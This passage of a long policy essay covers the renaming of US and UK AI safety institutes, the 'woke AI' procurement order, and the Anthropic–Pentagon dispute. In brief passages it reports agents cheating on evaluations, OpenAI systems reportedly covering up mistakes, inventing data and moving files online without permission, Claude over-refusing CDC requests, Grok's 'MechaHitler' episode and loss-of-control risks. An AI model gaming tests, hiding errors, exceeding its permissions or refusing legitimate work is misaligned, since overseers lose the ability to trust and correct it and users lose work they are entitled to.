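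The group was willing to drop bias from the remit, or at least accepted that whether it belonged there was debatable. It objected that the government had narrowed the remit in a way that might exclude loss of control, which many safety advocates considered the most important risk. Advocates who had promoted the language of security had particular reason to worry, because "security" usually implies an enemy, and loss of control may not involve one.

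In Britain, the worst version of this fear did not come true. In a letter and a written statement, both sent ten days after the warning, Kyle cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the government must not ignore them. The press release had no such passage. In the statement, Kyle added that the institute would be "critical to this mission". Officials then included "oversight and control" of highly capable systems in AISI's first grant fund under its new name, which offered researchers up to £200,000 each, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

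By late 2026 loss of control was the institute's most prominent subject. On 30 November the government published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

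Burnham responded by proposing four international "guardrails". The first is that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it goes wrong and step in. He asked the institute to publish proposed international standards, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His office called the agreement he wanted a compact on "AI safety", bringing the older word back into government use, while the institute kept "Security" in its name. The Center for AI Policy's other example, the power-grid system that doesn't work well, gets less attention in these documents, and the British remit may still cover such failures poorly.

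The American record is harder to judge. Lutnick's phrase "demonstrable risks" could exclude the risk of an AI system escaping control, if nobody has yet demonstrated such an escape. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the economy, encouraging other countries to use American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. NIST did not list loss of control by name, although secure deployment might include it.

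Other evidence suggests that CAISI's concerns extend beyond criminals and foreign governments. The Action Plan recommends that CAISI and other agencies prioritize research on keeping AI under human control. CAISI's research blog also has an article on AI agents that cheat on evaluations. An agent may find a way to get a high score without doing the task, even if no person intends harm. Such cheating is far less serious than escaping human control, but an institute concerned only with perpetrators would have little reason to study it, unless it merely wanted accurate scores.

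In 2026 it also became difficult to see what CAISI was finding. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing the results of its tests of frontier models (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November. One of the last assessments on its website concerns GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released ten days before Budd's letter. Outsiders can therefore no longer tell from CAISI's publications whether it still tests American models for loss of control, so it is unclear whether the Center for AI Policy's warning has come true in the United States.

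### Leaders, staff and money

The AI Security Institute's leadership looks fairly stable. Its directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer for personal reasons at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government now lists the institute as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. In 2025 it was part of the technology department.

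CAISI has lost two directors since April 2026. Collin Burns lasted less than a week, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the administration had fired the director it hired that month. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The Associated Press described the centre as "tiny" and said that other staff had left too.

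The White House has also taken a larger part in running the centre. In about April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage it with him. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others thought the centre might gain influence and money. House Republicans had warned in 2024 about officials informally pressuring AI companies, whereas these critics feared informal pressure on the officials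 who test those companies' models.

According to the Associated Press, CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. Representative Jay Obernolte said CAISI probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In January 2026 Kratsios told him it could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. In June the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

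Britain added £120 million for AISI in October 2026 to pay for testing and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Even spread over several years, that would probably exceed CAISI's budget for the same period. The British institute said bias was outside its remit and the American one did little work on it, yet the British institute grew while the American one struggled. Dropping the subject therefore cannot by itself explain how a government treats its testing body.

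### Did safety advocates cause either renaming?

Kyle cited a clearer focus, public expectations, national security and economic growth as reasons for the British change. He didn't credit any advocacy group. Hogarth's remark is only weak evidence that the people running AISI were comfortable with the new name, because a civil servant or appointee who disagreed with a minister would be unlikely to say so in the minister's press release. Amodei, the one outsider quoted, promised to keep working with the institute but didn't discuss why it was renamed.

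Many people suspected that Britain wanted to please the Trump administration. The announcement came three days after Vance's speech in Paris, and in the same week that Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The British government said it refused because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. The phrase "freedom of speech" also gives the suspicion some support, because it was a favourite theme of Vance's and had not been prominent in Sunak's account of the institute. The suspicion is still an inference from timing and wording. Vance's speech is unlikely to have caused the whole change, because a new team shared with the Home Office probably took more than three days to arrange. But Kyle could have anticipated the administration's views well before the speech.

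In the United States, Republicans were considering other names before Britain acted. The House Science Committee approved an AI Advancement and Reliability Act in 2024, which would have authorised a similar testing centre, according to the committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). Early in February 2025, Obernolte said he would reintroduce legislation to rename the US AISI the "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". Lutnick is therefore unlikely to have simply copied Kyle, and the name he chose included neither "safety" nor "security".

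The outcome was closer to what OpenAI requested than to anything the advocates proposed. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to "reimagine" the institute as a single "front door" to the government for AI companies. In June Commerce Secretary Lutnick made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" within the government. Carvão and colleagues treat this as a sign that the administration was siding with industry. The resemblance makes OpenAI's influence plausible, but Lutnick might well have had the same idea on his own.

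Safety advocates had instead asked for a stronger institute, in the case of Americans for Responsible Innovation, or defended the institute's biological work as a vital national security interest, in the case of NTI. Their arguments may have helped the institute survive, and its focus on cybersecurity and biosecurity matches what the advocates had told the White House. But the US AISI was set up to evaluate frontier models, and Biden's order had already named the same dangers, so officials could have kept those tests without listening to any advocate. The institute may also have survived because Lutnick valued NIST's scientists, whom he praised.

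Advocates put up little resistance to losing the word "safety". In February, the Center for AI Policy told American policymakers that copying the British name would be "fine" and that the name was not worth wasting time on, provided the institute kept working on both misuse and technical faults in AI systems.

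## What did the 2025 order on "woke AI" do, and how did safety groups respond?

Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan. The order concerns the political leanings of the language models that federal agencies buy. The plan covers most other parts of AI policy, including model tests and biosecurity measures that safety advocates had asked for. The administration therefore separated speech from security too, but it did so by issuing a separate order on speech, while most advocates left the subject out of their proposals.

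### The text of the order

In the purpose clause of the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that developers can build into AI. He gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Another refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but did so for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

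Trump's description of DEI is very broad. It includes distorting facts about race or sex, which few people would defend, and discrimination based on race or sex, which the AI ethics camp also opposes. But it also includes "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, so a model that accurately explained one of these ideas might seem to fit the description.

The binding part is much drier. Agencies may buy only large language models that developers have built in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

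- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

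The order applies only to federal purchasing, and Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. He gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to write guidance. New contracts would then have to require compliance, and a vendor that broke the terms and failed to fix the problem would pay for removing its model. Agencies had 90 days after the guidance to adopt procedures. Trump also told OMB to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems.

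In *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta (2025) noted how little the order's two parts have in common. Rozenshtein, a law professor, suspected that different people had written them, one to satisfy Trump's supporters and the other to limit the consequences. The section on definitions, for instance, does not define DEI. Rozenshtein also thought it important that OMB had to let vendors show neutrality by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer adds to every user's question. That softens the neutrality principle, but disclosure doesn't excuse a false answer under the first principle.

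### From the order to the contracts

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. It repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and performs, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask how the developer tested for bias, what its safety filters block, and whether it changed the model to comply with a foreign law. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their rules, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

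OMB exempted national security systems, although it encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It also excluded standards and test methods that agencies develop for general use, such as ways to find flaws by attacking a model. CAISI could therefore keep designing tests for dangerous capabilities without having to make them fit the neutrality principle.

The Energy Department turned the guidance into a contract clause in May 2026. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires contractors to ensure that a model's default answers don't promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The clause is stricter than the order, which forbids only intentional slant and lets a developer disclose a judgment instead of removing it. Contractors must also run "prompt-pair" tests where feasible. A tester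 might ask for a poem praising a Republican president and then one praising a Democrat, to see whether the model treats the requests alike.

The same clause requires tests for "demographic" bias. The letter also defines algorithmic bias as systematic prejudice or unfairness, mentions the government's duty to serve citizens equitably, and tells officials to assess the effects of AI purchases on civil rights. Republicans had attacked much of this vocabulary in Biden's policies, but the department used it in a letter meant to carry out an order against "woke AI". The department left out its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories, because it had not worked out how to apply the rules to research.

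The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, had more trouble. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a first draft from March, named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as a dogma. Under the draft, an AI system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the vendor's own "discretionary policies". A company's rule against explaining how to make a pathogen could well count as such a policy, so the draft might have overridden a safeguard against catastrophic misuse. Yet GSA also wanted vendors to report any change that weakened a model's "safety guardrails". It apparently valued the guardrails but wanted the government to decide when they applied to its own staff.

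In June GSA replaced the broad licence that contained the ban on refusals with a narrower one. It also removed the reference to DEI and promised vendors written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Companies still objected. According to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026), a trade coalition told GSA that contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", since many of them resell or build on models that others trained. Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts, asked GSA to withdraw the proposal.

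The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with a formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in partisan judgments, according to Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, but the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it at any time.

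| Document | What the vendor must do about slant | Names DEI | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Build in no partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can see them | Yes | Termination after time to fix the problem; vendor pays removal costs |
| OMB guidance, December 2025 | As in the order | No | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct a breach |
| GSA first draft, March 2026 | Make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Yes | Suspension; removal costs after termination |
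| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Favour no party, ideology or viewpoint by default | No | Withheld payment, suspension, poor performance record, termination |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | No | Suspension at any time; removal costs capped at 25% of the affected order |

By late 2026 a company could sell the same chatbot to two agencies under quite different definitions of neutrality. GSA probably softened its wording because vendors could not promise what the earlier drafts required and GSA needed them to keep selling.

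### Speech and security in the Action Plan

In its section on free speech, the Action Plan (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. It also recommends that the government contract only with developers whose models are free from "top-down ideological bias", and that CAISI study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers.

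The first recommendation was partly misdirected, because "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in the framework. R Street pointed this out, and *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, makes the same point about misinformation. The White House may have been thinking of the 2024 supplement on generative AI, which has entries on both subjects that Ted Cruz had attacked. Agencies kept using the framework. The Energy Department told contractors to follow it in May 2026, and GSA borrowed from its original version in June.

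In other sections the White House adopted much of the safety advocates' security agenda. CAISI would evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and check customers. The White House wanted this enforced, not left to voluntary promises. NTI had asked for better screening a few months earlier.

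The plan also admits that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", the same point AE Studio had used to open its meetings with Republicans. The White House therefore recommended research on interpretability (how models produce their answers) and on control, so that the military could rely on AI where lives are at stake. In *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, the law firm Steptoe expected the administration to address several safety issues "from a national security lens".

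The separation was incomplete because CAISI had duties in both areas, testing models for weapons knowledge and Chinese models for propaganda. Some research also serves both purposes. Frazier suggested on the Lawfare podcast that interpretability work might help show whether a model is truth-seeking.

The administration was also stricter about speech than about catastrophic risk, at least with AI companies. A vendor selling a chatbot to the government would have to meet a political standard to be paid, while CAISI's tests for weapons knowledge depended on the developer's cooperation.

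### Responses from safety groups

The plan received plenty of praise. The Center for Health Security welcomed its tests of frontier models and noted that they resembled a provision in Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI, so it was praising continuity as much as a new policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed to its own proposals in the plan. Anthropic, in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* (2025), welcomed the emphasis on safety testing but wanted stricter export controls and a requirement that developers disclose their safety practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises AI policy on catastrophic-risk grounds, titled a post *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* (2025).

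These responses give little indication of what the groups thought of the order. A biosecurity centre can support DNA screening without endorsing a political test for chatbots. Advocates who had spent months telling Republicans that safety was not about speech had an obvious reason not to comment on the order, but that doesn't show that they stayed silent. A group may have objected in a meeting or a short post that few people saw.

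Some groups that work mainly on speech and markets did publicly criticize the order. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, attacked it in *President Trump's War on "Woke AI" Is a Civil Liberties Nightmare* (2025). R Street, which liked the plan's light regulation, warned that the order could undo much of the good the plan might achieve. A safety group could have taken R Street's position, praising the tests for weapons while objecting to tests for ideology, without abandoning the distinction between the two. But it would have risked annoying the officials whose support it wanted for CAISI.

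### Is the order itself control of speech?

R Street mainly objected that neutrality is a worthy aim but a poor legal standard. Neither "top-down" nor "bias" has a formal definition, so each administration can decide what they mean, and a future Democratic administration could use the same power against different answers. R Street quoted Greg Lukianoff, the head of a free-speech organisation, who said that things get "hairy" when the government decides what such principles mean in practice. It also thought the order clashed with the administration's own view that government should stay out of private platforms' decisions about speech.

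Supporters answered that the government was only choosing what to buy. Legal Insurrection's *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI* (2025) reported that Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist, celebrated the order as a refusal to buy models that default to a Black George Washington. The article predicted that opponents would call this censorship, and replied that the aim was to ground publicly funded AI in facts.

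The supporters are probably right on the law. Rozenshtein relied on *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the government could fund family-planning projects on condition that they did not include abortion counselling. The government may have views of its own and may pay for services that reflect them. Later cases limited this power by holding that the government may not use its money to control what a contractor says outside the funded work. Trump's order seems to respect that limit, because a company may still sell what Rozenshtein called "WokeGPT" to other customers. R Street also thought a conflict with the First Amendment unlikely, and considered state laws such as Colorado's a more serious problem because they bind private companies directly.

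The order's practical effect depends on whether a company keeps a separate version of its model for the government. A vendor can easily give federal users different instructions by changing the system prompt. Retraining a model is expensive, and a company that did it to pass a federal test would probably sell the retrained model to the public too. Rozenshtein expected companies to change the system prompt. DiResta, who studies online manipulation, was less sure about fine-tuning, the later training in which developers shape a model's manner and values.

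The House Judiciary staff's warning about officials' informal leverage over companies also applies here. Under GSA's final clause, officials may test a model for ideology and suspend it whenever they like, and the March draft would have let them keep the tests secret. This gives them more direct power over a model's answers than anything the staff documented under Biden, although it covers only models the government uses. Anyone who found the staff's warning persuasive should be uneasy about the order, even if it is lawful.

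Officials also have to decide what counts as neutral. Rozenshtein thought a democracy could reasonably buy a tolerant model that gives many views a fair hearing, but he considered a model with no values at all impossible. DiResta gave the example of vaccines and autism: a truthful model will say that vaccines don't cause autism, and many people on the right will see that answer as biased. In such cases the two principles can conflict.

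Disclosure, which DiResta and Rozenshtein both favoured, avoids some of these disputes but allows odd results. Weeks before the order, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after the company told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts. A vendor that disclosed such an instruction could fairly argue that it had met the neutrality principle, while a vendor that told its model to be polite about race without disclosing it might not be able to.

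### Did safety research supply the evidence?

Safety researchers had produced one of the most quotable findings about bias in models. *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper by Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. The researchers had models choose between two outcomes at a time, then gave each outcome a score, or utility, that best predicted the choices. Larger models chose more consistently, which the researchers took as a sign that values emerge as models grow, whether or not anybody intends them.

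To compare how a model valued human lives, the researchers varied the number of people and their country. For each country, they modeled utility as *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives and *a* and *b* are fitted to the model's choices. The "exchange rate" between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their curves give equal utility. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

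The ratios are less precise than they sound. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e*^((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*). When a model barely distinguishes between ten deaths and a hundred, *a* is small, and a slight preference for one country becomes a very large ratio. A ratio of ten to one may therefore partly reflect the model's low sensitivity to the number of deaths.

Forced choices cause another problem, because a model that considers all lives equal still has to pick one. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that measurements of models' values change considerably with small changes in question format, and used the finding about lives as a case study in how a narrow test can mislead. That finding is decent evidence that GPT-4o's choices had a pattern, but much weaker evidence that the model would sacrifice Americans if it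 had the power to.

The paper's political use was obvious from the start. In February 2025 Hendrycks, who also advised Musk's xAI, told WIRED that election results might be a good default for steering a model's views, which would have tilted it slightly towards Trump (*An Adviser to Elon Musk's xAI Has a Way to Make AI More Like Donald Trump*, 2025). A developer who did that would be deliberately building in a partisan judgment, which the order forbids unless users can see it. The America First Policy Institute also cited the research. In October 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, Arctotherium, applied the method to race and sex in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* and reported that most models valued white lives less than others.

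None of this shows that the paper influenced the order. Trump cited no research in the order, and his three examples are all things chatbots had drawn, refused to do or told users. The example about misgendering and nuclear war resembles the paper's forced choices, but people had been sharing Gemini's answers to that question since February 2024, a year before the paper appeared.

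## Did the Trump administration accept the distinction?

The administration accepted the distinction only in part. During 2026 Trump's officials began to review the most powerful models before release, mainly because of concerns about cyberattacks and national security, the grounds safety advocates had offered. In the same year Trump called Anthropic, the large AI company most closely identified with safety, "woke" in a dispute about weapons and surveillance. Officials seem to have set policy on the dangers separately from how they labeled the people who warned of them.

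### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published a talk calling AI a "real and mysterious creature", not a predictable machine. He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's fears, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. David Sacks, an investor and then Trump's "AI and crypto czar", replied on 14 October that Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025).

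The complaint was about market power, and Ted Cruz had made much the same one in 2024. Six days after his own complaint, Sacks added a political one. When Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys", Sacks replied that the real issue was the company's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states such as California.

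404 Media interpreted Sacks as referring to Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 and its opposition to the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. SB 53 is a poor example of "woke AI" because it doesn't address bias or political speech. Opposition to the moratorium is a slightly better example, since blocking it also protected Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, but nearly every Republican senator had also voted to drop the moratorium.

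The charge of regulatory capture deserves more weight. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so a law requiring one would cost it less than it would cost a rival that had none. But the law's revenue threshold exempts the startups Sacks said he was defending. Amodei (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, says in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the company had proposed an early version of that exemption.

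Amodei published that statement on 21 October in reply to "inaccurate claims", without naming Sacks. He wrote that Anthropic and the administration wanted the same thing, citing a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, the offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, praise for the AI Action Plan, and a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. On bias, he pointed to a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most competitors' models. He added that no company's model is balanced in every answer.

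The study covered a model that Anthropic had since replaced, and companies naturally cite studies that suit them. Still, it was more evidence than Sacks offered in the posts that 404 Media quoted, in which he mentioned no biased answers. Amodei never wrote that SB 53 has nothing to do with a model's politics. By defending Claude's neutrality instead, he accepted that people could fairly judge a safety company on its model's neutrality. This was probably prudent for a company that sold to the government under an order against "woke AI", but it did not challenge Sacks's confusion of the two subjects.

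On 4 December Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties to repair relations. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that they discussed export controls and the shared aim of winning the AI race. Anthropic's leaders also met with the Pentagon about a contract that day, and those negotiations went much worse.

### What the Pentagon dispute was about

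The dispute is unusually well documented because Anthropic later sued. Judge Rita Lin set out the record in August 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

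Amodei explained the restrictions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Both restrictions were only written terms, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to stop a prohibited use.

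Neither limit concerns bias or content moderation, and the America First Policy Institute had itself warned against AI-enabled mass surveillance. But the dispute exposed a weakness in the advocates' appeal to national security. They had told Republicans that safety would serve the military, and the military replied that it would decide for itself what was safe.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (as the administration calls the defence secretary), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into all AI contracts. The order came under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". On 24 February he told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it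 to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since they treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, Trump announced that the country would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights, and told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Lin suspended the measures in March in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), noting that no American company had received the supply-chain label before.

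### What part did the "woke" label play?

Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Trump's post. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, wanted an "approval role" in operations, grown more hostile in the press, and questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. He later explained that the "approval role" referred to the December meeting, where Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to either limit. Michael also warned of "hidden biases or backdoors", but he was describing sabotage, not progressive opinions.

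In Lin's account of the memo, nobody complained that Claude gave left-wing answers. Michael also kept negotiating, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". He probably would not have kept trying to buy the product if he had thought it was ideologically corrupt.

Refusals came up in the case only as a side issue. Government lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, whose safeguards may well have treated legitimate questions about disease as suspicious. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that anyone at the agency thought the limits were malicious.

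Two courts then reached different conclusions about the government's motive. The second ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), concerned a separate order under a different law. The blog Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion's main passages in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
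|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Trump's and Hegseth's public orders; a supply-chain designation under a law that targets sabotage by an "adversary" | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under a broader 2018 law |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims, including free speech | For the government, 2–1 |

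Lin quoted "woke" and "effective altruism" as evidence that the government was punishing a point of view, so those words helped Anthropic in her court. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the law protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Neither court found that officials had acted because of the company's support for AI regulation in general. Both rulings are compatible with a contract dispute that Trump and Hegseth then described in culture-war terms.

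This makes "woke" a poor guide to what officials objected to. It also means a company could not have avoided the label by leaving bias out of its policy proposals. Trump applied it to Anthropic even though the company had gone further and advertised its models' neutrality.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law could matter more than the insult. The majority held that a supplier, even with good intentions, can pose a risk by manipulating a product to deny the user some function, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, training a model to refuse a pathogen recipe might also count if the Pentagon wanted the recipe, even if the developer had clearly separated bioweapons from bias. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought "manipulate" required deception and that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor that enforced its restrictions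 openly.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

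Conservatives disagreed about the affair. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation filed briefs for Anthropic, while Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed one for the government. Calvert (2026), at the American Enterprise Institute, another conservative think tank, criticised officials in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* for "flimsy allegations" and for attacking a business on social media.

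In the June Miami Herald article *From oversight to coercion*, the philosopher Michael Gregory, who is not on the right, argued that the administration routinely labels basic protections "woke" to make them politically difficult for companies to keep. The Pentagon case supports this only in part. Anthropic feared that the ban on doing business with it would cost it billions of dollars in revenue, but Hegseth could have imposed that ban without mentioning ideology. Gregory also described the two limits as built into the product, when they were only terms in a contract.

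### Conservatives who still saw thought control

Some conservative writers still rejected the distinction outright. The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence*, an essay from around the time of the Pentagon dispute, calls AI companies' guardrails "the infrastructure for automated censorship". It argues that "safety", like "misinformation" during the COVID-19 pandemic, is a respectable name for suppressing opinions. Its main evidence is that chatbots lecture users about gender, including in response to the old puzzle about misgendering someone to stop a nuclear war.

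Unlike most critics, the essayist also explains how catastrophic risk and censorship might be connected. He or she argues that people who want to halt AI development give "intellectual cover for the censorship crowd", because their demand is so extreme that controlling what a model says looks moderate by comparison. This is possible, but the essay includes no example of a company or official who adopted a content rule as a compromise with people who wanted a halt. The essayist also concedes that some people in the field sincerely fear superintelligence.

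The essay does point to a problem that narrower bills can't solve. Even if advocates keep bias out of a bill, they can't keep it out of the products that shape the public's idea of safety. Most people never read SB 53. They encounter AI safety when a chatbot declines a request, and they can't easily tell whether the company was worried about a weapon, a lawsuit or offending someone.

George Rasley of Conservative HQ, a news site for activists on the right, raised a different objection in September 2026 in *Don’t Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence*. He took the dangers fairly seriously. He described how OpenAI's systems had attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company weeks later. He also cited OpenAI's disclosure that its systems had covered up mistakes, invented data and moved files onto the open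 internet without permission.

Rasley rejected the proposed watchdog. Amodei wanted a role for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, but Rasley dismissed its staff as "globalists" who believe in open borders and "genderless pronouns". He also repeated a New York Post report on the links between METR and Anthropic. It is reasonable to ask about those links, since an evaluator should be independent of the companies it evaluates. The staff's supposed views on pronouns have no bearing on whether they can tell that a model is hiding its mistakes. Rasley had accepted much of the factual case for concern about AI but still objected to the people making it, and rewording a proposal would not remove that objection.

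### Why the tech right singled out safety groups

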